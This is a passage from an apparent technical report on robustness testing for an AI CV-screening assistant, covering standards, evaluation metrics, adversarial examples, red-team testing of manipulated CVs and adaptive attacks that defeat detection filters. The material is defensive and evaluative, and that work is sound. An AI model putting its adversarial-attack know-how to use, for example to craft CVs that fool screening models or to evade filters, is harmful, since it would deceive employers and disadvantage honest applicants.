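| Heading in Clause 11 | Question for the recruitment assistant |
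|---|---|
| Life cycle triggers | Does a new language model, a new parser or a newly discovered attack require fresh tests? |
| Adversarial testing | Which kinds of manipulated CV must testers try, how many of each, and what counts as a successful attack? |
| Attacker knowledge assumptions | Does the attacker learn only whether an interview follows, or can they score draft CVs on a licensed copy of the assistant? |
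| Composite and red-team testing | How much time and freedom do testers get to look for failures that nobody listed, and may they combine attacks? |
| Acceptance criteria | What share of manipulated CVs may win an undeserved place on the shortlist before the assistant fails? |

The threat model states what the attacker knows, can do and can spend. Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge can greatly change a test result. Suppose manipulated CVs succeed 2% of the time when the attacker sees only interview invitations, and 40% of the time when the attacker can practise on a licensed copy of the software (both figures are illustrative). If the standard lets providers choose either assumption, the software company could truthfully report 2%, and an employer would need to read the threat model to learn that this figure excludes attackers who can practise on a copy.

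Red teaming, in which people or programs make structured attempts to find failures and routes to misuse, is useful because it does not depend entirely on a list of known attacks. That also makes it hard to standardise, since two good red teams given a week with the assistant might well find different problems. Bisconti and Galisai point out that independent laboratories should get similar results from the same test, but that the test must still leave room for new techniques.

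According to the page numbers, the heading for the acceptance criteria is on the same page as the start of the next clause and the headings for red-team testing and tests of model exploitation. The criteria can therefore fill only part of a page, which almost rules out a detailed list of pass marks by sector and attack but leaves room for a general rule for setting and justifying them. The section on threats to generative models, the most relevant one for the assistant, also seems to run to about a page at most.

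Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the introduction also allows providers to use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible, since there may be no known defence that suits every product, but two providers could follow the standard and still protect their systems quite differently.

### The international standards on neural networks

While the European robustness standard is missing, the closest substitute is the international ISO/IEC 24029 series. Part 1 gives an overview of assessment methods, Part 2 covers formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, and Part 3 covers statistical methods, which measure performance on test data. CEN and CENELEC have adopted Part 1 as a European document, but adoption alone does not create the presumption of compliance.

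Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), is still a draft. It defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no product could achieve, but makes the goal manageable by requiring a description of the system's intended domain. For an assistant intended for English and German, in-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions inside that domain, such as a German CV with a damaged layout, while out-of-domain robustness concerns inputs from outside it, such as a Polish CV. Testing the Polish CV helps employers understand what happens if they use the assistant for Polish, but does not extend its intended domain to Polish.

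The draft is fairly demanding about procedure but contains no pass mark for any particular kind of product. The provider must specify the changes that the system should withstand, set thresholds and justify them in writing. It must test each change separately where possible and also test meaningful combinations, so the software company would test the assistant on padded CVs, CVs with damaged layouts, and CVs with both problems. Once the assistant is in use, the provider must collect representative data at regular intervals that depend on the risk, and check the data against the same thresholds.

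Tamponi and colleagues criticise the series for covering only neural networks and for treating them as if they were all alike. The restriction to neural networks only partly affects the recruitment assistant. Its language model is a neural network, and the draft explicitly includes text, but a parser with hand-written rules and the code that turns scores into a ranked list fall outside the scope.

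ISO and IEC have also begun a separate project on how to assess resilience. DIN's *Information technology* dates its start to 17 February 2026.

### Who should set the numbers

The official drafts mostly prescribe a procedure and let the provider set the pass mark. The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, for example, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but, according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, does not specify acceptable levels.

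The JRC brief defends this approach on the grounds that standards may be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. It argues that they should mainly set criteria for choosing measures and conditions for testing them, adding requirements for particular sectors only where necessary. Bisconti and Galisai give the best reason for keeping numbers out of general standards: a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

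Tamponi and colleagues reply that requirements can hardly be both general enough for every sector and precise enough to guide each provider to the right tests, as the JRC wants. They add that the Commission, in its request, allows for specifications for particular domains and expects at least a range of technical options. They propose a layered approach. General standards would define shared principles and terms. Domain standards would list the changes that matter in each field, with their causes and possible remedies. The European standards organisations would also maintain a repository of tests, metrics and benchmarks, to which providers could propose additions.

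The two camps are closer than this suggests, because Bisconti and Galisai also want sector profiles and would let those profiles set thresholds. In practice, the camps disagree about how much can safely wait for the profiles. None of the drafts on Portail Qualité's list is specific to hiring, so for now only the general layer would apply to the recruitment assistant.

Under the ISO/IEC draft, the software company would have to assess each part of the intended domain against its own threshold. Suppose the assistant orders 93% of English pairs correctly and 85% of German ones (illustrative figures). If 80% of the pairs are English, the average is 91.4%, which passes the 90% criterion. But an employer whose pairs are only 30% English would get 87.4% from the same product. Separate thresholds would expose the weakness in German before that employer bought the product.

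The procedure can't make products comparable, however, because a competitor could use gentler rewrites and a looser limit, justify both in writing, and still meet the same standard.

A domain standard for hiring could solve much of this by specifying the rewrites, the languages, the occupations and how to count a changed decision. Setting the pass mark too would be riskier. With a 5% limit on changed decisions and no minimum accuracy, the most accurate language model in Chen and Xiao's CV tests would have failed, while two far less accurate keyword-matching programs would have passed. Even well-chosen limits for both measures might suit a tool that shortlists 50 people from 500 but be too lax for one that picks a single finalist.

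For hiring, a common test with mandatory reporting therefore seems better than a common pass mark. But common tests become less useful over time because developers can tune their products to them. Tamponi and colleagues note that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, so they want a repository that changes faster than a standard. Under their proposal, however, methods that providers contribute remain informative until the standards organisations officially adopt them. Until then, a provider that switched to a newer and harder test would gain no legal advantage, while a competitor that kept using the old test in a cited standard would still be presumed compliant.

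## Testing performance when conditions change

No standard specifies tests for hiring tools yet, so the software company has to design its own. It measures the recruitment assistant's performance under normal conditions, lists the changes it expects in use, and collects or creates data for each change. It then measures performance again on that data and compares the results with an acceptance criterion it chose beforehand.

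Suppose the company wants to claim that the assistant also works on scanned applications. A panel of recruitment experts decides whether each applicant belongs on the shortlist, and the company counts how often the assistant reaches the same decision. The assistant agrees with the panel on 94% of 2,000 clean applications, meaning files exported directly from a word processor. The criterion for scanned applications is 85% agreement. These figures, and all later ones for the assistant, are illustrative.

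### The baseline

Every later comparison depends on the 94%, so the company should first check how reliable it is. Experts can disagree. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked 15 domain experts to review hiring criteria and pairs of CVs that deliberately differed in qualifications, and the average agreement was 81%. If two equally good panels would agree on only 90% of applications, the assistant's 94% agreement with one of them may partly reflect that panel's habits, perhaps because the company tuned the assistant on that panel's decisions.

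Language models can also give different answers to the same input. Roy and colleagues therefore ran each CV 20 times per model, even with a setting meant to minimise random variation. The software company could at least run its clean applications twice. If 2% of decisions change between identical runs, a rewrite that changes 3% of them has probably had little effect.

### Simulated damage and real change

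Tamponi and colleagues note that text can vary by character, word or sentence, so the company's list might include typing errors, synonyms and a chattier style. For page images, it might include blur, noise and crooked scans. These are all synthetic corruptions, because testers can produce them with a program. A natural shift arises in actual use, when a new employer starts using the assistant, applicants come from another country, or CVs arrive in another language or in the style of a later year.

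Synthetic corruption makes it easier to identify the cause of a failure, because the tester damages a copy of an application and changes nothing else. ISO (2025), in its draft on statistical methods, calls the original and the copy a "minimal pair". Natural data usually come as two separate sets that differ in several ways. For instance, the people who send scanned applications might also be applying for different jobs. To test whether scanning caused the failures, the company could retype 200 of the scanned applications and run them as clean files. If agreement rose to about 94%, scanning was probably the cause.

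Synthetic corruption can be too mild a test. PureDocBench, a test of document-reading models, contains 1,475 pages in three versions: clean, digitally degraded, and physically recaptured, as when someone photographs a page. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores out of 100 for several models. Six of them, including DeepSeek-OCR 2 and MinerU2.5-Pro, lost 3 to 7 points on the digitally degraded pages but 10 to 15 on the recaptured ones. The report's own model, OvisOCR3, lost 7.8 points on recaptured pages, about half as much as its predecessor. The developer was assessing its own product, but the result suggests that this kind of robustness can improve quickly.

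A more dramatic case comes from a 2026 competition in which systems had to answer numerical questions about PDF documents and identify the passage that justified each answer. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (Bondarenko and Nikitin, 2026) describes a system that got both parts right on 85.3% of the validation tasks but scored 13.58% on the final test, placing 149th of 163. The validation documents were clean digital files, while the test documents were low-resolution scans with a watermark across each page. When Bondarenko and Nikitin later simulated such scans from the validation documents, they reproduced only the part of the drop caused by text-recognition errors, so a simulation alone would probably have understated the problem. The winning team scored 85% on the same scans, so the documents were readable.

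The best-known example of a natural shift in a deployed product is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The developer had reported that the model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At Michigan, the figure was 63%. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap, but the developer's figures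 would still have misled a hospital that relied on them.

*The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of roughly 1,000 AI medical devices, which found that most of the recalled devices from public companies had never undergone clinical testing.

### Four ways to measure the damage

The simplest measure is the drop from the baseline. If $A_0$ is the accuracy on clean data and $A_c$ the accuracy under change $c$, the drop is

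$$\Delta_c = A_0 - A_c.$$

The assistant agrees with the panel on 82% of 2,000 scanned applications, a drop of 12 percentage points from its clean accuracy of 94%. Some researchers prefer retention, the share of clean accuracy that remains, which here is $82/94$, or about 87%. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) uses average and worst-case versions of retention to compare 18 systems on 812 text-rich images. Systems with higher clean accuracy were not necessarily more robust, and performance fell much more on charts and tables than on ordinary documents. The software company should therefore separately test CVs that list skills in a table.

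A small drop in accuracy can reflect a low starting score rather than robustness. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested how well models recognise typographic features such as fonts. Google's Gemini-3-Flash scored 66.7% on clean images and 17.3 points lower on blurred ones. Qwen3-VL-8B looks far more robust because it stayed between 46% and 53% under every condition, but Gemini still scored 49.4% on the blurred images, about the same as Qwen. In *GlotOCR Bench* (2026), which tests text recognition in many writing systems, image damage caused only small absolute drops for the least supported scripts because accuracy on them was already close to zero.

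Mean corruption error combines many kinds of damage into one number. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in 2019 with ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. If $E_{s,c}$ is the system's error rate under corruption $c$ at strength $s$, and $E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}$ is that of a reference system, then over $C$ corruptions

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}.$$

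Dividing by the reference keeps the hardest corruption from dominating the result. For the assistant, the natural reference is the previous version. Suppose the new version's error rates under three strengths of blur add up to 48 points, compared with 60 for the previous version, while its error rates under three strengths of typing errors add up to 24, compared with 20. The ratios are 0.8 and 1.2, so their mean is 1, the same as if nothing had changed, although the new version makes a fifth more mistakes on CVs with typing errors.

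Worst-group accuracy avoids this kind of averaging by reporting only the lowest result:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_{g} A_g,$$

where $A_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$. Of the 2,000 scanned applications, suppose that 1,500 came from office scanners and 500 were phone photographs. The assistant agrees with the panel on 1,320 of the first group (88%) and 320 of the second (64%). That makes 1,640 in total, or 82%. If only 5% of the files had been phone photographs, the average would have been 86.8%, and the assistant would have passed while still failing more than a third of the people who photographed their CVs.

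The measure depends on testers choosing the right groups, and it can miss unstable treatment of individuals within them. Roy and colleagues found no statistically significant overall difference between Indian surnames from protected castes and tribes and other surnames. But after they removed two required qualifications from one CV, the model GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 under one surname and 78 under another.

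The last measure is calibration error, which compares a system's stated confidence with how often it is right. The tester sorts $n$ decisions into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share of correct decisions in a group and conf its average confidence. Suppose the assistant reports 95% confidence on 1,200 of the scanned applications and is right on 1,020 of them (85%). On the other 800 it reports 75% and is right on 620 (77.5%). The calibration error is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.025 = 0.07$, or 7 points. If recruiters double-checked only the less confident decisions, they would overlook 180 of the 360 mistakes.

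The meaning of the assistant's ordinary scores from 0 to 100, which are not probabilities, depends on the language model. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated each model's own "shortlist" and "reject" decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that interviews everyone who scores above 60 could therefore get a longer or shorter shortlist after the software company changes models, even if the applicants are just as good as before.

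### From a score to a verdict

A different sample of scanned applications would have given a slightly different figure, so the company needs a margin of error for the 82%. If the applications are a random sample and $\hat{p}$ is the observed share, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.82 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{2000}} \approx 0.82 \pm 0.017.$$

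That gives a range from 80.3% to 83.7%. If the company repeated the test many times, about 95% of the ranges it calculated this way would contain the true rate. The entire range is below 85%, so the assistant fails, and an unlucky choice of applications probably doesn't explain the failure.

With 200 applications, the same 82% would have had a range of 76.7% to 87.3%, so the company could not have ruled out that the assistant met the criterion. A result of 86% on 2,000 applications would also be inconclusive, because its range of 84.5% to 87.5% extends below 85%. The company should decide before the test whether the observed figure or the lower end of the range has to reach 85%. The lower end seems better for a hiring tool, because otherwise applicants bear the risk that the tool passes because of a lucky sample.

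After a failure, the company can improve the assistant or narrow the claim. It might teach the assistant to recognise phone photographs and pass them to a recruiter. If the assistant recognised 475 of the 500 photographs and agreement on the remaining 25 stayed at 64%, it would agree with the panel on about 87.6% of the files it still handled. The range would then lie entirely above 85%. The company would also have to test how reliably the assistant recognises photographs, how many good scans it passes on by mistake, and whether recruiters have time to read the extra files. It would need new applications for the retest, because it designed the repair around the old ones.

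Some failures are so serious that the company hopes to see none at all. Suppose it feeds the assistant 300 unreadable files, and each time the assistant correctly sets the file aside for a person instead of scoring it as zero. This does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 tests is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

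$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.00994.$$

The company can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. For $n$ tests without a failure, this upper limit is approximately $3/n$, so the company would need about 3,000 such tests to claim a rate below 0.1%. A single failure among the 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The bound holds only for cases drawn the same way as those in the test. If the company made its 300 files by copying 10 damaged CVs 30 times each, it would have evidence from about 10 cases, and the bound would be close to 26%. The bound also does not apply to files that an attacker designs to defeat the parser, which need a different kind of test.

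### Rewording, order and format

Language models can react to changes that a human reader would hardly notice. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, along with an average of about 20 rewordings of each problem written by a language model. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems in their original wording, but it answered every version correctly for only 38.2% of them.

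The second figure sounds worse than it is, because it falls as the number of rewordings grows. A model that solved 93.4% of the originals and then failed each of 20 rewordings independently just 4.4% of the time would score about 38%. Some rewordings may also have changed the original answer. A second language model checked for this, but Thakur and colleagues did not have people verify it. The models lost 48.9% of their correct answers under the most harmful rewrite, which turned a problem into a series of smaller questions and could easily have left out a fact. But they also lost 11.7% when the rewrite only added blank space, which is hard to explain by a change of meaning.

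Even among the correct answers the models were most confident about, 18.5% became wrong when the problem was reworded. The results also give a rough idea of how many rewordings a test needs. One rewording per problem revealed only 30% of the problems on which a model's result could change, five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%.

Formatting changes can have similarly large effects. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated the worked examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, varied by 18 to 29 points in three open models. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranged from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an @ sign, though its average of 69% suggests that most separators worked reasonably well. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. An applicant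 can't change the assistant's prompt, but an engineer could change the separator while tidying it up, so the company should repeat its tests even after small edits.

Part of the problem may be how researchers mark the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. With conventional automatic scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When another language model judged whether each answer was right, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Conventional scoring often marked correct answers as wrong because they didn't match the expected form.

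This is a strong objection to some earlier findings, but it leaves much unexplained. Thakur and colleagues also used a language model as the judge and still found large effects. Individual verdicts can also change while the average stays stable. When Hua and colleagues had people check a sample, the verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of questions and varied with the template for the other 27%. The average matters to a company comparing two models, but an applicant cares about the decision in their own case. Language-model judges also need checking. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 judging prompts and found no feature of their wording that consistently increased agreement between different models' scores.

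The order of candidates is a particular concern in hiring. Roy and colleagues wrote 210 CVs for 14 jobs and asked four current open-weight models to compare them in pairs. All four models picked the stronger candidate more often when that candidate's CV came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that CV came first. In lists of four CVs, the strongest CV fared best when it came last.

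The recruitment assistant avoids this problem by scoring each application separately. That is probably the right design, but it doesn't remove the sensitivity to presentation. Chen and Xiao found the same sensitivity in models that also scored each CV separately.

### Unlisted changes and familiar test data

A tester can measure only the changes on the list. Before the competition, Bondarenko and Nikitin looked for duplicate documents, measured passage lengths and verified that the files were intact. They did not look at the test pages themselves, and they estimate that checking whether the pages were scans would have taken minutes. The software company could reduce the risk of missing a change by asking several employers for a random sample of recent applications, with the applicants' details protected, and reading them before it finalises its list. The sample won't include next year's CV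 templates, which is one reason to keep testing after release.

The opposite problem is test data that overlap with the training data. If the company took its test CVs from public websites, the language model may have been trained on them, perhaps along with comments on how good they were. The 94% would then partly measure memorization. ISO recommends keeping the content of test data independent of the training data as far as is practical, but a company that licenses a model often can't inspect its training data.

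The company can commission a few hundred new CVs, keep them private, and have the same panel assess them. If the assistant agreed with the panel on 94% of the old clean applications but only 87% of equally difficult new ones, the 94% baseline would be too high. The measured drop for scanned applications could then be too large or too small. If the model had seen only the clean applications, the true drop would be smaller than 12 points. If the scanned set also contained CVs the model had seen, the 82% could be too high as well.

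## Testing resistance to inputs crafted to cause errors

Testing with scanned or reworded CVs measures how often the recruitment assistant fails on inputs that arise in ordinary use. An attacker looks for inputs that make it fail, so the software company has to search for the worst input an attacker could produce, or prove that no damaging one exists within stated limits. Researchers developed both methods mainly on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories.

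### Average accuracy and the worst case

Neural networks can misclassify a picture after a change that people usually can't see. Szegedy and colleagues first showed this with adversarial examples, which they made by slightly altering the pixels of images that a state-of-the-art classifier had labelled correctly (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*).

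One test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The attack can change every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A network with ordinary training labels 94.78% of the unaltered pictures correctly and 0.0% of the attacked ones. More modern designs have the same weakness. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), a small vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from over 98% to a few percent under attack.

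A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and if each can take 17 levels, the picture has about $10^{3780}$ permitted versions. An ordinary test set contains only one of them. A network can classify nearly all the others correctly and still misclassify a nearby version of every picture in the test set.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that is high when the network gives little weight to the correct label. The worst-case objective replaces each picture's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause:

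$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, $L$ the loss and $\delta$ the attacker's change. The formula still averages over pictures, so a good result doesn't guarantee anything about a particular picture.

The limit $\varepsilon$ caps the size of the change, as measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker may adjust every pixel a little. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets an attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels. The $\ell_0$ norm is the number of altered values, regardless of how much each one changes. A good score at 8/255 under $\ell_\infty$ does not show that a model resists a sticker, which changes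 a small area completely.

The formula omits the attacker's knowledge because the maximum covers every permitted change, including those no attacker would find, but that knowledge matters when someone runs a test. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and can calculate which changes do the most damage. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times.

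The formula also counts every error as a success for the attacker, but an applicant benefits only from errors that raise their score. When testing the assistant, the company should therefore search for the largest undeserved gain in score, which is closer to what Gilmer and colleagues call a targeted attack.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training approximately minimises the worst-case objective. For each batch of training pictures, a program searches for a damaging change within the limit, and the network learns from the altered pictures with their correct labels. The next search runs against the updated network.

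The result depends on the quality of the search. According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an early version with a fast search resisted the attack it had trained on but failed against attacks that used more computation. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a version with a stronger search, published at a conference in 2018, still classifies 44.04% of pictures correctly under attack and 87.14% without one. The method has lasted unusually well for this field, and Jiang, Zhao and colleagues still call it the most effective defence for vision models in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025).

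### What attacks and proofs can establish

An attack can show that a network fails on a picture by finding a damaging change, but finding none doesn't show that the picture is safe, because the search may have been too weak. An accuracy of 70% under attack is therefore an upper bound on the network's robustness, and a better attack could lower it. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard in general, which makes it impractical for large networks.

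Certification proves that no change to an input within a given size alters the network's output. The proof can fail even for pictures on which the network is safe, so the share of pictures that are both correctly labelled and certified is a lower bound on the network's accuracy under such changes.

RobustBench lists one network with both a measured accuracy under attack and a proven minimum. The measured figure is 32.64% and the proven one is 32.24%, so the true value lies between them. But the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The leading entry reaches 73.71% under attack, but the leaderboard gives no proven figure for it, so its robustness might be lower than reported. For now, a buyer who wants a proven figure has to accept a much less accurate network.

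Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, gives proofs for larger networks. The tester makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and takes the label the network assigns most often. Suppose the company smooths the component that recognises phone photographs, so that the assistant can pass them to a recruiter. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$ to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network labels 90% of the noisy copies "photograph" ($p_A = 0.9$) and 10% "scan" ($p_B = 0.1$).

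If an attacker moves the original image by an $\ell_2$ distance $d$, the noisy copies of the new image still overlap heavily with those of the old one. That overlap limits how much the vote can change. The leading share can fall no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$ and the other can rise no higher than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. At $d = 0.3$, the vote could narrow from 90–10 to about 75–25. The two shares meet at the certified radius:

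$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr) = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$$

No change smaller than 0.64 can make the smoothed component switch from "photograph" to "scan".

More noise can increase or reduce the radius. With $\sigma = 1$ and the same votes, the radius would double to 1.28. But noise also obscures the picture, and if the leading share dropped to 70%, the radius would shrink to 0.52. The company also has to estimate the shares from a finite number of copies. If all 300 of 300 copies received the same label, it could claim at 95% confidence that the leading share was at least 99%, which gives a radius of about 1.16 at $\sigma = 0.5$. To certify a larger radius at the same noise level and confidence, it would have to run the network on more copies of each page.

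### What a radius of 0.64 means on a real page

Suppose the component reads colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values. A change of 0.64 spread evenly across the image moves each value by less than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. Camera noise that moved every value by one step would change the image by about 1.5, more than twice the radius. Turning a single black pixel white changes it by about 1.7.

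The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a missing comma, a coffee stain or a page that shifts by one pixel in the scanner. Gilmer and colleagues point out that such a shift is subtle to a person but large under any of these norms for most images. The component may well handle all of these changes correctly, but the company can't cite the certificate as evidence that it does, and has to run the tests for ordinary changes as well.

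A certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, so if the component wrongly labels a clean scan as a photograph, smoothing can certify the wrong label. The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies, so it no longer holds if an engineer later runs the network only once to save computing time.

The method has no direct equivalent for the text of a CV, because you can't add 0.5 to a word. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say certification is one of the things researchers lost when they moved from image classifiers to language models. They list random changes to the input among the defences for language models, but they say none of those defences makes a system's security formally quantifiable.

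### Defences that passed their authors' tests

By 2018, Carlini and Wagner, partly with Athalye, had shown in three papers that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. Gilmer and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of finding the most damaging change to an input. If a defence makes the search harder without removing the damaging inputs, a weak attack fails to find them and the defence looks stronger than it is.

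As another defence, researchers tried to detect attacked inputs by their statistical traces. This can work if the attacker commits to a method first and the defender then trains a detector on the results. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for inputs that fool both it and the classifier, and Carlini and Wagner broke many detectors this way. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is an adaptive attack.

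To make results comparable, RobustBench runs a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. The benchmark's paper, *RobustBench*, reports that when a large study re-tested published defences with AutoAttack, almost all were less robust than originally reported. Three CIFAR-10 defences from 2019 and 2020 on the leaderboard have less than 0.3% accuracy under attack.

A standard attack soon has the same problem as any fixed test, because a defence can happen to suit it. RobustBench therefore also records the lowest accuracy that anyone has found. Four entries consist of a robust network with an extra component added:

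| Added component | Network alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, leading network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Every component seems to help under AutoAttack, but under the strongest known attack, every combination does worse than the network alone. The components may not be harmful, since equally thorough attacks on the original networks might lower their figures too, but the leaderboard is no longer evidence that the components help.

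Testers must know the defence and design their attacks specifically against it. Suppose the company adds a filter that flags manipulated CVs. In the first test, 4% of 500 manipulated CVs get past it, but the testers wrote all of them before the filter existed. The company then gives new testers the filter's code and a week to work with it, and 35% of their CVs get through (both figures are illustrative). The company should report the 35% in its technical documentation, along with what the testers knew and how long they had, because the 4% applies only to attackers who haven't noticed the filter.

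The company can also check the test itself. An attacker with more knowledge can always use the same attacks as one with less, so if a defence seems to do better against the stronger attacker, the test was almost certainly faulty. Gilmer and colleagues call this result "hardness inversion". If the testers with the code had got only 2% of their CVs past the filter, the company should have suspected their methods before it credited the filter. A faulty test can still pass this check, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes genuine progress on defences as hard to identify even for people who follow the field.

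### The best results and their cost in accuracy

The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, which trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, correctly labels 93.68% of unaltered pictures and 73.71% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the leading network correctly labels 75.22% of unaltered pictures and 42.66% under attack. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so these published results may not be the best possible today.

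Comparing the leading robust network's 93.68% with the 94.78% of the leaderboard's undefended network understates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the undefended network is an old and much smaller design. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5% right, so the leading robust network makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures.

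Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same design, which better isolates the effect of the training. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the robust models were 8.5 points less accurate on average. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 17.5 points, or 14 when only exact design matches are included. The most robust ImageNet model got 78.80% right without an attack and 62.12% with one, at a limit of 4 steps. The 62.12% may be a little high, because the model uses MeanSparse and was tested only with AutoAttack.

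Researchers disagree about whether robust training must reduce accuracy. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis that finds the trade-off inherent and later work that claims to reconcile robustness with accuracy. The figures are consistent with a real but shrinking loss of accuracy. Robust ImageNet models averaged 62.6% accuracy on unaltered images in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024, though some of that gain surely comes from better model designs.

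Whether a robust model's lower accuracy on unaltered pictures is worth accepting depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Suppose an ordinary ImageNet model gets 91% of unaltered pictures right and none of the attacked ones, while the robust model gets 78.8% of unaltered pictures and 62.1% of attacked ones right. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when attackers alter more than about 16% of the pictures. Few products face that many attacks. But mistakes are rarely equally harmful, and one successful attack on a building's face-recognition system could do more harm than making a hundred employees try the door twice.

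### Physical objects and models that read images

An attacker who alters a physical object can't set individual pixels, and the alteration has to work at different distances and angles, in different lighting, and after the camera has processed the image. Researchers have still fooled classifiers with altered stop signs, and face-recognition systems with specially made glasses. Both alterations were easy to see, so $\varepsilon$ is a poor limit for a physical test. The tester should instead specify what the attacker can place in the scene and where the camera will be.

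Models that take both images and text can also be attacked through the images. If the company replaced the assistant's parser with a model that reads page images directly, an applicant could alter the pixels of a CV without changing a word. The file reaches the model exactly as the applicant made it, so small changes are far more practical than on a road sign.

One line of defence adapts adversarial training to these models. Many of them use CLIP, a network that converts images into numbers the rest of the model can process. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) lists several methods that retrain this network on images altered to cause errors, including Robust CLIP and Sim-CLIP. Jiang and colleagues describe methods that need less computation, which adjust only the prompts or look for mismatches between what the image shows and what the text says. A mismatch check is a detector, so the company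 would have to test it against attackers who know about it. Jiang and colleagues find that defences tuned to a fixed attack are often less effective against adaptive attacks and attacks that cross from one medium to another.

Text is harder to attack automatically than images, which makes testing less reliable. A program can adjust a pixel gradually, guided by whether each change strengthens the attack, but it has to replace words outright. Rando and colleagues report that people still outperformed automated methods at finding the worst inputs for language models. A CV test that relies on a program alone could therefore overstate the system's robustness, and the same problem affects adaptive tests of the safeguards against misuse.

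### Whether small changes matter in practice

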